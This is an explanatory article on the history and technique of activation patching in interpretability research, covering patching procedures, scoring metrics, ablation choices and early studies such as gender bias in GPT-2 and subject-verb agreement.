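# The history of activation patching as a method in interpretability research

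## How a patching experiment works

Activation patching is a method for finding out which parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. An experimenter runs the network on one input and saves some of the numbers it computes along the way. The experimenter then runs it on a second input, replacing a few of its internal numbers with the saved ones, and measures how much the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field in which researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms people can follow. Researchers mostly use it on language models, the kind of network behind chatbots.

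Anyone with a copy of a network can read and change every number in it, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. But Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe in *Causal Abstraction* that although researchers already have all the low-level causal facts about a network, in the form of vectors and weights, those facts do not convey the principles behind its behaviour. Patching tries to narrow the gap between these facts and principles by tying a change in one identifiable part to a change in one identifiable output.

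### The parts of a language model

A language model takes text and predicts what comes next. It processes the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Models differ in how they split text. Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, uses four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). A lookup table then turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019 that appears often in this literature, each list has 1,600 entries.

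The embeddings pass through a stack of layers (48 in GPT-2 XL). Each layer computes something from the list of numbers at a token position and adds the result to that list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and every position has its own.

Attention heads, one of the two kinds of component in a layer, move information between positions. A head gives each available position a weight, then copies over a mix of their information in those proportions. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* uses the example "The Eiffel Tower is in". Earlier layers might work out the tower's location at the position of "Tower", and a head could then copy it to the position of "in", where the model needs it to predict "Paris". In models of this type, no position can draw on information from a later one.

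The other component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. It multiplies that position's list of numbers by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting value, and multiplies by a second matrix to return the list to its original length. The values in the middle are the neurons.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the residual stream into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. A logit on its own therefore has no absolute meaning, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based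 Language Models*.

Training fixes a model's weights, which are matrices. The activations, the numbers that flow through these matrices, change with every prompt. Patching replaces activations without changing the weights.

### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) explain the procedure with two landmarks. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", with the answer "Paris", and the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome".

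1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the experimenter stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt, and the experimenter records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one component's activation with the stored value from the clean run.

The third run is identical to the second up to the patch. Every later component that uses the patched value then recomputes its output, and the change spreads towards the logits. If "Paris" is now the more likely output, the patched component carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

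Lincroft and colleagues show an example in PatchLens, a browser tool they built for people without a technical background. They copied the residual stream at "Tower" after layer 20 into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model's prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

The results of some patches are known in advance. Both prompts begin with "The", and its activations can't depend on later words, so they are the same in both runs and swapping them changes nothing. Replacing the whole residual stream at the last position after the last layer must produce "Paris", because the logits are computed directly from it. The informative patches are between these extremes, at the layers and positions through which the information travels.

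Each patched run tests one choice of component, so experimenters usually test many components in turn and plot the results as a grid. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so testing each one separately at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs.

### Scoring the result

A patch rarely flips the answer outright, so the experimenter needs a scale. The usual one compares the patched run with the other two:

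normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

Each term is the value of some output measure in that run. A result of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. The result can fall outside that range, for instance when a patch pushes the model further towards "Rome".

The logits below are invented to show the arithmetic. The measure is the logit difference, which is the logit for the correct answer minus the logit for a chosen wrong one.

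| Run (invented numbers) | Logit for "Paris" | Logit for "Rome" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17.0 | 11.0 | 6.0 |
| Corrupted | 10.5 | 14.5 | −4.0 |
| Patched | 11.5 | 13.5 | −2.0 |

The normalised effect is (−2 − (−4)) ÷ (6 − (−4)) = 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2. The patch closed a fifth of the gap, but the model would still answer "Rome".

Two other common measures are the probability of the correct answer and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary with those from the clean run. It multiplies each token's clean probability by the logarithm of its ratio to the new probability, then adds up the results. The sum is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they become more different, so a helpful patch lowers it.

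The measured effect of a patch depends on the metric. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only tokens in the vocabulary, the invented logits would give "Paris" a probability of 0.998 in the clean run, 0.018 in the corrupted run and 0.119 in the patched run. The normalised effect would then be about 0.10 when measured by probability, about 0.47 by KL divergence and zero by the number of correct answers.

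The disagreement comes from the exponential step between logits and probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

### Denoising and noising

The procedure above, which researchers call denoising, copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether the clean behaviour returns. In noising, the experimenter instead stores activations from the Colosseum run, inserts one into the Eiffel Tower run, and checks whether "Paris" becomes less likely.

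Denoising tests whether the patched activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour when the other activations start out corrupted, while noising tests whether the model needs the clean activation to maintain the behaviour when the others start out clean. Because the other activations differ between the two tests, a component can matter in one and not in the other.

### What the experimenter has to decide

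Every patching result depends on at least five decisions.

- What to patch. The options run from the entire residual stream at one layer, through the output of an MLP or a single attention head, down to one neuron. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, describe the trade-off: layers are few and quick to test but each holds many kinds of information, while neurons are precise but numerous, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.
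- At which token positions. A patch can cover a single position, such as the last token of the landmark's name, or all of them at once. Patching position by position usually requires two prompts of equal length in tokens, so that each activation has a counterpart.
- With what value. The replacement can come from a run on another prompt, or it can be zero, an average over many prompts, or a value disturbed by random noise.
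- In which direction, denoising or noising.
- How to score the output.

Zero is the easiest replacement value to insert, but a component may seldom output zero in normal use, in which case the later layers receive input unlike anything they processed in training. A value from another prompt is at least one that the network produces. For that reason, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) consider it "probably the most principled" option in *The Hydra Effect*.

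Mueller and colleagues class this option, known as resample ablation, as mean ablation with a sample size of one. That holds for a single run. McGrath and colleagues explain that the methods differ over many runs, because mean ablation inserts one average activation, whereas resample ablation inserts many different activations and averages their effects. In a nonlinear network, the two methods can give different results.

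All five decisions depend on the choice of prompts, because patching can only reveal what differs between them. Heimersheim and Nanda start with "The Colosseum is in" and vary the prompt paired with it. Activations from "The Louvre is in" help find the components that process the landmark, while activations from "Il Colosseo è dentro" help find where the model represents the prompt's language. Comparing prompts that end in "the city of" and "the country of" identifies the part of the model that selects which kind of fact to recall. The Eiffel Tower and Colosseum pair gives no information about how the model registers that the sentence is in English or that a place name should follow, because both prompts share these features.

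An experimenter can also produce the corrupted run without a second prompt, by adding random numbers to the embeddings of the landmark's tokens. This is called Gaussian noising. The alternative, symmetric token replacement, swaps the landmark for a similar one with the same number of tokens.

### One procedure, several names

Different research groups arrived at similar procedures and named them separately, and the names do not line up neatly.

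"Causal mediation analysis" is the broadest term. It comes from statistics, where it separates the part of a cause's effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the part that does not. Vig and colleagues brought it to language models in 2020. Geiger and colleagues use "interchange intervention" for swapping activations between two inputs to test whether a network follows a hypothesised algorithm. "Resample ablation", from Chan and colleagues in 2022, usually means noising with a value from another prompt.

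"Causal tracing" is the least consistently used of the four terms. Meng and colleagues introduced it in 2022 for a method that corrupts the prompt with Gaussian noise, but other writers have since applied it to denoising in general. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using the term.

The term "activation patching" has no settled definition. Geiger and colleagues found that some papers reserve it for swaps between inputs, others include setting activations to zero or to an average, and at least one extends it to arbitrary transformations of an activation. They propose treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, use "activation patching" more broadly, for all these techniques. Older names also remain in use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives "causal tracing" and "interchange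 interventions" as alternative terms for patching. Two papers that use the same name may therefore have run different experiments, and readers can tell only from their descriptions of the prompts, values and direction of patching.

### Main steps, 2020 to 2024

- April 2020: Vig and colleagues measured how individual neurons and attention heads contribute to gender bias in language models. In the same month, Geiger, Richardson and Potts released an early study using interchange interventions.
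- June 2021: Geiger and colleagues set out causal abstraction, a framework for comparing a network with a simpler algorithm.
- February 2022: Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to look for the place where GPT models recall facts.
- November 2022: Wang and colleagues used path patching, which follows the influence of one component on another, to describe a circuit in GPT-2 small.
- April 2023: Conmy and colleagues automated part of the search for circuits. In the same year Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, described a way to estimate the effects of many patches at once from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes.
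- July 2023: McGrath and colleagues reported that later parts of a model can partly make up for a component that an experimenter has disabled.
- September 2023: Zhang and Nanda compared corruption methods and output measures to see whether the choice alters the findings.
- March 2024: Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, in *AtP*, examined where the gradient shortcut fails and proposed a corrected version.
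- April 2024: Heimersheim and Nanda published practical advice on running patching experiments and reading their results.

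## Removing neurons and attention heads

Patching grew out of the simpler practice of disabling part of a network to see what stopped working. Researchers usually disabled, or ablated, a unit by holding its activation at zero while the network ran. Mueller and colleagues trace pruning, an older, related method, to the late 1980s, when researchers cut networks down until they were small enough to interpret by hand.

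### Ablation experiments before 2020

If a unit responds strongly to one kind of picture, it is natural to guess that the network needs that unit to recognise that kind. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested the guess on image classifiers. They scored each unit by how much it favoured one class:

selectivity = (highest class average − average for the other classes) ÷ (highest class average + average for the other classes)

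A unit with the same average activation for every class has a selectivity of 0, and a unit active for only one class has a selectivity of 1. The researchers then zeroed each unit and measured how much the network's error rose. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, selectivity hardly predicted the rise in error (a rank correlation of 0.095). In a larger network that classified small colour photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so zeroing the more selective units tended to raise the error less.

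These figures combine errors across all classes, which can hide a unit's role. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) examined classes separately and found that some single units were important for particular classes, even though removing them had little effect on overall accuracy.

*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) also applied ablation, to networks that generate images. The researchers first looked for units whose activity matched the location of an object, such as a tree, in the finished image. Because this match was only a correlation, they then set groups of units to zero ("off") and to a constant chosen for the object ("on"). A separate model marked which pixels showed trees. The difference in tree area between the "on" and "off" images, averaged over many images and locations, gave the units' average causal effect. In images of churches,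 zeroing more of the tree units removed more of the trees but left the buildings in place. Objects tended to depend on several units, so testing units one at a time would have missed part of the effect.

Grammatical number was an early target in language models. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the verb has to agree with "boys", although "car" is closer. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied this agreement in an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and carries a memory forward. They zeroed the network's 1,300 units one by one and checked whether the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

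Two units had especially large effects when zeroed individually. When a singular noun came between a plural subject and its verb, zeroing unit 776 cut accuracy from 92.0% to 48.0%, which is about chance. Zeroing unit 988 had a similar effect for singular subjects, cutting accuracy from 87.2% to 54.2%. In the simplest sentences, where at most an adverb or two separated subject and verb, zeroing any single unit did no harm. Other units also encoded the subject's number, but the next noun disrupted their signal. On a collection of natural sentences, zeroing unit 776 still had a clear effect but zeroing unit 988 did not, so testing only on those sentences would have missed unit 988's role.

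Two studies from 2019 removed attention heads from translation models and measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) used an English–French model that scored 36.05. One at a time, they zeroed the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. Only eight ablations changed the score significantly, and four of those raised it.

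The other 88 heads could still matter jointly, even though each was dispensable on its own. When Michel and colleagues removed heads cumulatively from the whole model, quality held up only until about 20% were gone. In BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words, the limit was about 40%. Some layers also relied on many heads at once. Reducing the last layer of attention between source and translation to its best single head lowered the score by more than 13 points.

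Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, multiplied each encoder head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, then continued training with a penalty for open gates. On English–Russian translation, closing 38 of the 48 gates lowered the BLEU score by 0.15. The last heads to be removed had recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject.

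Voita and colleagues let the rest of the encoder adjust as they removed heads, so their figure shows how few heads a model needs when it can adapt to losing the others. Michel and colleagues kept the weights fixed and measured how much the existing model depended on its heads. Patching also keeps the weights fixed, but other components can partly compensate for a missing one even without retraining.

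### Information a model contains and information it uses

While some researchers were deleting units, many more were training probes. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text, such as whether a word is a noun, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the network may not use it.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, cite two results that support the worry that probes can detect information a model doesn't use. Hewitt and Liang showed in 2019 that, under certain conditions, probes beat chance even at predicting linguistically meaningless noise. Ravichander and colleagues found that models encode linguistic properties that their task does not require. To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers had to change the information and watch the output.

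Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt in *Under the Hood*, working on the same verb-agreement problem. They paused an LSTM just after it had read the subject of a sentence and used probes to predict from its activations whether the verb should be singular or plural. They then used the gradient of the probes' error to move the activations a small step in the direction that would reduce that error. The LSTM read the rest of the sentence as usual.

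The model's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on grammatical but meaningless sentences. The edit required knowing the right answer, so it was not a practical way to improve a model, but it showed that the probes had picked up features that affected the model's later predictions.

Elazar and colleagues went the other way and removed a property altogether. They worked on BERT's final representation of each word, using a method called iterative nullspace projection:

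1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, for example the part of speech, from the representation.
2. Remove the directions that the classifier relies on. For one direction *w* of length 1, this replaces the representation *h* with *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*, which leaves nothing of *h* along *w*.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains and repeat, until no classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
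4. Pass the result to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

Deleting any large part of a representation is likely to do damage, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
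|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

Probe accuracy was a poor guide to how much the information mattered to the model. Probes could identify the start of a phrase 85% of the time, yet removing that information did not harm BERT's performance.

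The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because BERT's representation has 768 dimensions and removing any 738 directions destroys nearly all of it. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the experiments. In two of them, grammatical relations and detailed parts of speech, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones.

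The researchers then tried two methods that remove less information. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between that class's average representation and the average of the rest. For grammatical relations, removing these 41 directions lowered word accuracy to 79.5%, compared with 94.0% after removing 41 random directions. LEACE, which provably removes everything a linear classifier could use, lowered accuracy to 86.8%. BERT therefore does seem to rely on the property, but its estimated importance fell from 87 percentage points to about 15 with mean projection and about 7 with LEACE.

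### Choosing a replacement value

Ablating a component raises the same difficulty, because the result depends on the value that replaces its output. The three common choices work as follows:

- Zero ablation overwrites the component's output with zeros.
- For mean ablation, the experimenter first runs the model on a reference set of prompts and averages the component's output, usually separately for each token position. The average then replaces the output on the test prompt.
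- Resample ablation takes the replacement from a prompt drawn at random from the reference set.

A hypothetical example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a unit has an activation of 9 when the subject is singular and 11 when it is plural. A later layer computes 3 × (activation − 10) and adds the result to the score for a plural verb.

| Replacement (invented numbers) | Activation | Added to the plural verb's score |
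|---|---|---|
| None, singular subject | 9 | −3 |
| None, plural subject | 11 | +3 |
| Zero | 0 | −30 |
| Mean | 10 | 0 |
| Resample | 9 or 11 | −3 or +3 |

Zeroing the unit makes the model favour a singular verb ten times as strongly as a real singular subject does, rather than making it neutral about number. The zero point is also arbitrary. Another network could use −1 and 1 in place of 9 and 11 and not subtract 10 in the later layer. It would give the same output for every prompt, but zeroing the unit would add 0 instead of −30.

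Mean ablation avoids this problem because it keeps the usual level of 10 and deletes only the variation around it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) makes the general point that mean and resample ablation delete what varies across the reference set and preserve what is constant. Researchers can use this to isolate a narrow task while leaving general grammar processing intact, as Wang and colleagues did in their 2022 circuit study. The result therefore depends heavily on the reference set. If every prompt in it had a plural subject, the mean would be 11, and ablating the unit on a plural prompt would change nothing.

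The mean is also flawed as a replacement, because the unit in the example never outputs 10. If a later layer computed (activation − 10)², it would get 1 on every real prompt but 0 with the mean. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, show that the mean is the best constant replacement when the later computation is linear and the error is a squared distance. In a strongly nonlinear model, it can be arbitrarily bad.

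Resampling always inserts a value that the unit produces on some input, but the value may carry false information. Li and Janson illustrate this with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, the sensible output is 50% for each label, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, about 0.69. Inserting the component's value from the other input makes the classifier certain of the wrong label, so the divergence is infinite. They call the first kind of damage deletion and the second spoofing. To find how much a component contributes, an experimenter needs the effect of deletion, but an ablation usually measures both.

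Experiments have disagreed about whether setting activations to zero is more disruptive than setting them to their mean. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation too aggressive, because the extracted model had to keep more components to perform well. But in 2018, Morcos and colleagues had found that setting units to the mean did significantly more damage than setting them to zero in their photograph classifiers. One plausible reason is that those networks applied a function that turns every negative value into zero, so zero was probably an ordinary activation for many units.

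### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces a component's output with the constant *a*\* that minimises the average difference, over a set of prompts, between the ablated model's predictions and the original model's. They search for *a*\* by gradient descent, starting from the component's mean output.

No replacement chosen independently of the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant. If a method draws its values at random, its average loss is the average of the losses those values would cause as constants, and none of these can be lower than the best constant's loss. Since zero, mean and resample ablation also remove all information about the prompt, Li and Janson attribute any extra damage these methods cause to spoofing.

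Li and Janson found that the extra damage was large when they ablated each attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. In this task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". They also tried counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement activation from a copy of the prompt with different names and so leaves most of the context in place.

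| Method | Average effect of ablating one component (KL divergence) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was 33% of the effect under mean ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 11% of that under zero ablation. Li and Janson interpret this to mean that spoofing accounted for at least two thirds of the effect mean ablation measured for a typical component. The correlations matter more to researchers who only want to rank components. Mean and resample ablation ranked them in roughly the same order as counterfactual ablation did, and zero ablation matched that order noticeably less well.

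The choice of ablation method also affects judgements about circuits, the subsets of components and connections that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour. Li and Janson took the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand, ablated everything outside it, and compared it with circuits found by an automatic search. With the other ablation methods, the search found circuits with fewer connections and 84–85% less error than the hand-made one, but with optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error. Li and Janson count this in favour of optimal ablation because the hand-made circuit came from a careful study of the model and should be close to right, though this argument will not persuade someone who doubts that circuit.

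Optimal ablation also has drawbacks. It needs a separate optimisation for every component or circuit, which makes it impractical for search methods that test thousands of candidates in turn. It also doesn't remove spoofing entirely, since any value a component takes may convey information to later layers. And because the constant is trained to preserve the model's predictions, a small effect shows only that a well-chosen fixed value can replace the component's output, not that the component normally does little.

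## Swapping activations between two inputs

Ablation tests how a model performs without the information in one of its components. In April 2020, two groups of researchers instead replaced a component's activations with those from a run on a related input. One group was measuring how much of a language model's gender bias passes through each neuron and attention head. The other was testing whether a network had learned a particular procedure for logical inference.

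### Direct and indirect effects

The gender-bias study took its definitions from causal mediation analysis. Robins and Greenland had worked on the problem in epidemiology in 1992, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl gave general definitions in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001).

Pearl's example is a drug that gives some patients headaches. They take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug therefore acts on the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

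Let Y(*a*, *b*) be the average outcome when *a* is whether patients take the drug, and their aspirin intake is whatever it would be in situation *b*. Pearl's three effects are then:

- total effect = Y(drug, drug) − Y(no drug, no drug)
- natural direct effect = Y(drug, no drug) − Y(no drug, no drug)
- natural indirect effect = Y(no drug, drug) − Y(no drug, no drug)

For the direct effect, patients take the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. For the indirect effect, they go without the drug but take as much aspirin as it would have led them to take. Pearl calls these effects "natural" because each patient's own habits determine the aspirin dose. For a "controlled" direct effect, the researcher gives everyone the same aspirin dose.

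The natural direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect is the effect of the drug without aspirin, which is zero. If aspirin alone also does nothing for her, the natural indirect effect is zero too, yet the total effect is a full recovery.

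Pearl proves that, in general, the total effect equals the natural indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change. For this patient, the reverse change means withdrawing the drug but leaving the aspirin, which prevents her recovery. Counting recovery as 1, the total effect is 0 − (−1) = 1. In a linear system, reversing a change only reverses the sign of its effect, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

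The same patient illustrates why denoising and noising can disagree. If the patient starts with no treatment, adding aspirin achieves nothing, so a denoising-style test would indicate that aspirin doesn't matter. But removing aspirin from the full treatment undoes the recovery, so a noising-style test would indicate that it is essential. In Pearl's terms, both tests measure natural indirect effects, but from opposite baselines.

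Doctors can rarely measure natural effects. They would need to know how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken if treated, and they can only find out by treating that patient. But a researcher can run a neural network on the same input repeatedly, with or without any change.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treated neurons and attention heads as mediators, the role aspirin plays in the earlier example. According to Mueller and colleagues, this study made causal methods more widely popular in interpretability research.

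They measured bias as the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it. For a nurse, that is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". They then replaced the profession with a word for the gender that goes against the stereotype, so "nurse" became "man".

| Prompt | Probability of "he" | Probability of "she" | Ratio |
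|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

Because the ratio varies widely between prompts, Vig and colleagues used proportional changes where Pearl used differences. Let *r*(*a*, *b*) be the ratio when the model processes prompt *a* while one component takes the value it had on prompt *b*:

- total effect = *r*(man, man) ÷ *r*(nurse, nurse) − 1
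- natural direct effect = *r*(man, nurse) ÷ *r*(nurse, nurse) − 1
- natural indirect effect = *r*(nurse, man) ÷ *r*(nurse, nurse) − 1

The total effect for this prompt is 13.1 ÷ 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find a neuron's indirect effect, the researchers ran the nurse prompt with that one neuron set to its value from the man prompt. This is activation patching, although they didn't use the name.

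For the neuron experiments, they combined 17 templates, such as "The ___ slept because", with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts, and patched neurons at the position of the profession. The average total effect in GPT-2 small was 112.3, compared with 0.12 in a copy with random weights, so the bias came from training. The average was 129.4 for stereotypically female professions and 15.2 for stereotypically male ones.

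The attention experiments used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with the possible endings "was caring" and "was screaming". The first ending makes sense if the pronoun refers to the nurse, and the second if it refers to the farmer. The researchers changed "she" to "he" and recorded how much weight each attention head gave to each position in the sentence. They then swapped those weights rather than the head's output.

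GPT-2 small has 144 heads. Vig and colleagues built up a set of heads one at a time, always adding the head that most increased the joint indirect effect. Ten heads were enough to match the effect of swapping all 144, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. The other 134 heads may still have had an influence. Many heads reduced the effect when swapped, so the figure for all 144 is the net result of increases and decreases.

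The choice of sentences also affects these figures. For the main results, the researchers dropped sentences with a negative total effect and the lowest quarter of those with a positive one. That left 87 of 160 sentences for GPT-2 small, with an average total effect of 0.249, compared with 0.115 across all 160. The ten heads therefore account for the bias in sentences where the model clearly shows it.

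### The ratio and the logit difference

The bias measure has a simple relation to logits. Softmax divides by the same sum for every word, so the sum cancels in a ratio of two probabilities:

P("he") ÷ P("she") = *e*^(logit of "he" − logit of "she")

The ratio is the exponential of the logit difference. In the nurse example, the logit difference is about −1.98 for the nurse prompt and 2.57 for the man prompt, a change of 4.55. Raising *e* to that power and subtracting 1 gives about 94, which differs from 92.6 only because of rounding. Judging from the two definitions, the logit difference, which Zhang and Nanda recommended in 2023, is close to a measure researchers were already using in 2020.

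The two measures rank the effects on any single prompt in the same order, but one large effect can dominate an average on the 2020 scale. If a patch raises the logit difference by 1 on one prompt and by 7 on another, the average change is 4. On the 2020 scale, the two effects are about 1.7 and 1,096, and their average of about 549 comes almost entirely from the second prompt.

The exponential also complicates one of the study's main conclusions. Vig and colleagues compared the effect of swapping many components at once with the sum of their separate effects. For attention heads, the two figures differed by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the version of GPT-2. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects added up to 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3. The researchers concluded that heads work mostly independently and that neurons amplify one another.

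Part of this contrast may come from measuring effects as ratios, because contributions that add in logits multiply in a ratio. If ten components each multiply the ratio by 1.6 and don't interact in any other way, their separate effects are 0.6 each, or 6 in total, but their joint effect is 1.6¹⁰ − 1, about 109. If each multiplies the ratio by only 1.02, the sum is 0.20 and the joint effect is 0.22. Total effects were around 100 in the neuron experiments and around 1 or less in the attention experiments, so this arithmetic alone would produce a large gap for neurons and a small one for heads. The published averages aren't enough to determine how much the components also interacted in other ways, partly because neurons in successive layers may carry the same information, which the sum would then count several times.

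For heads, the direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect, which Vig and colleagues found surprising in such a nonlinear model. They traced this to the fact that swapping a head changed the outcome by about the same amount whichever prompt the rest of the model was processing, a condition that the aspirin patient violates. When they plotted the two changes against each other for every head and sentence, the fitted line had a slope of 1.04 and explained 78% of the variation. The condition held approximately here, but later work on interactions between components found cases where effects don't add up this way.

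Vig and colleagues also checked whether their conclusions depended on how they scored the output. In GPT-2, broadly the same components mattered under three other measures. Results for the large version of BERT were less consistent. BERT fills in blanks rather than predicting the next word, so there is no single obvious way to score a two-word ending. A few heads accounted for most of the effect under one scoring scheme but not under another.

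### Subject–verb agreement

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) used the same method to study how a model makes a verb agree with its subject, a question that Lakretz and colleagues had studied by ablation. They divided the probability of the wrong verb form by that of the right one, then changed the subject's number, for example from "author" to "authors". They sampled 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures, which differed in the material around the subject and verb.

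When the verb came straight after its subject, the total effects in GPT-2 models were between 1,000 and 5,000, far above those for gender bias. The gap looks smaller on the logit scale. If every prompt had the average effect, the logit difference would change by about 6.9 to 8.5, compared with about 4.7 for gender bias in GPT-2 small.

Finlayson and colleagues then swapped neurons one at a time and looked at the 5% with the largest indirect effects in each layer. In GPT-2, these effects grew towards the last layers when the subject and verb were adjacent. When anything came between them, even one adverb, the effects peaked at the embeddings and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. The researchers took these two patterns as evidence of two separate mechanisms for agreement. XLNet, a model that learns to predict words in many different orders, showed only the second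 pattern.

The two curves may differ at least partly because of where GPT-2 needs the information, not only how it processes it. GPT-2 predicts the next word from the last position in the prompt. If the researchers swapped neurons at the subject, as Vig and colleagues did at the profession, then in the adjacent case they were patching the position GPT-2 predicts from, and even the last layer could affect the prediction. With an adverb in between, attention heads have to move the information to a later position. After that, changing the subject's activations has no effect, whatever mechanism the model uses. XLNet predicts from a placeholder for the missing word, never from the subject, which would fit its single pattern.

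Other findings don't depend on this explanation. Structures that linguists would consider similar tended to share more of their most influential neurons, and the effects spread over more layers in larger models. Finlayson and colleagues found no consistent pattern they could interpret in the attention heads, in contrast to the gender-bias study.

### Testing a network for an algorithm

The other study from April 2020, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020), began with a hypothesis about what a network computes. It concerned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "They are holding flowers" entails "They are holding plants" because flowers are plants, but the reverse is not true. Adding "not" to both sentences reverses the relation, so "They are not holding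 plants" entails "They are not holding flowers".

The researchers built a dataset of 2,678 sentence pairs in which the two sentences differ by one word. In 1,202 pairs, that word falls under a "not". A version of BERT trained on a standard inference dataset answered 94.4% of the pairs without "not" correctly but 2.2% of the pairs with it, as if the "not" were absent. After further training on negated pairs, its accuracy on them rose to 90.0%, even though the test words had not appeared under negation in that training.

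A short procedure solves every pair:

1. Compare the two words that differ, and store in a variable called *lexrel* whether the first entails the second or the second entails the first.
2. If the sentences contain "not", return the reverse of *lexrel*.
3. Otherwise, return *lexrel*.

BERT could be accurate without working this way. If it does work this way, one of its internal vectors should play the same role as *lexrel*. Geiger and colleagues considered 36 candidates, taken from each of BERT's 12 layers at three positions: the two words that differ and a special token at the start of the input. Probes could read *lexrel* accurately at 34 of the 36 locations, so they ruled out few candidates.

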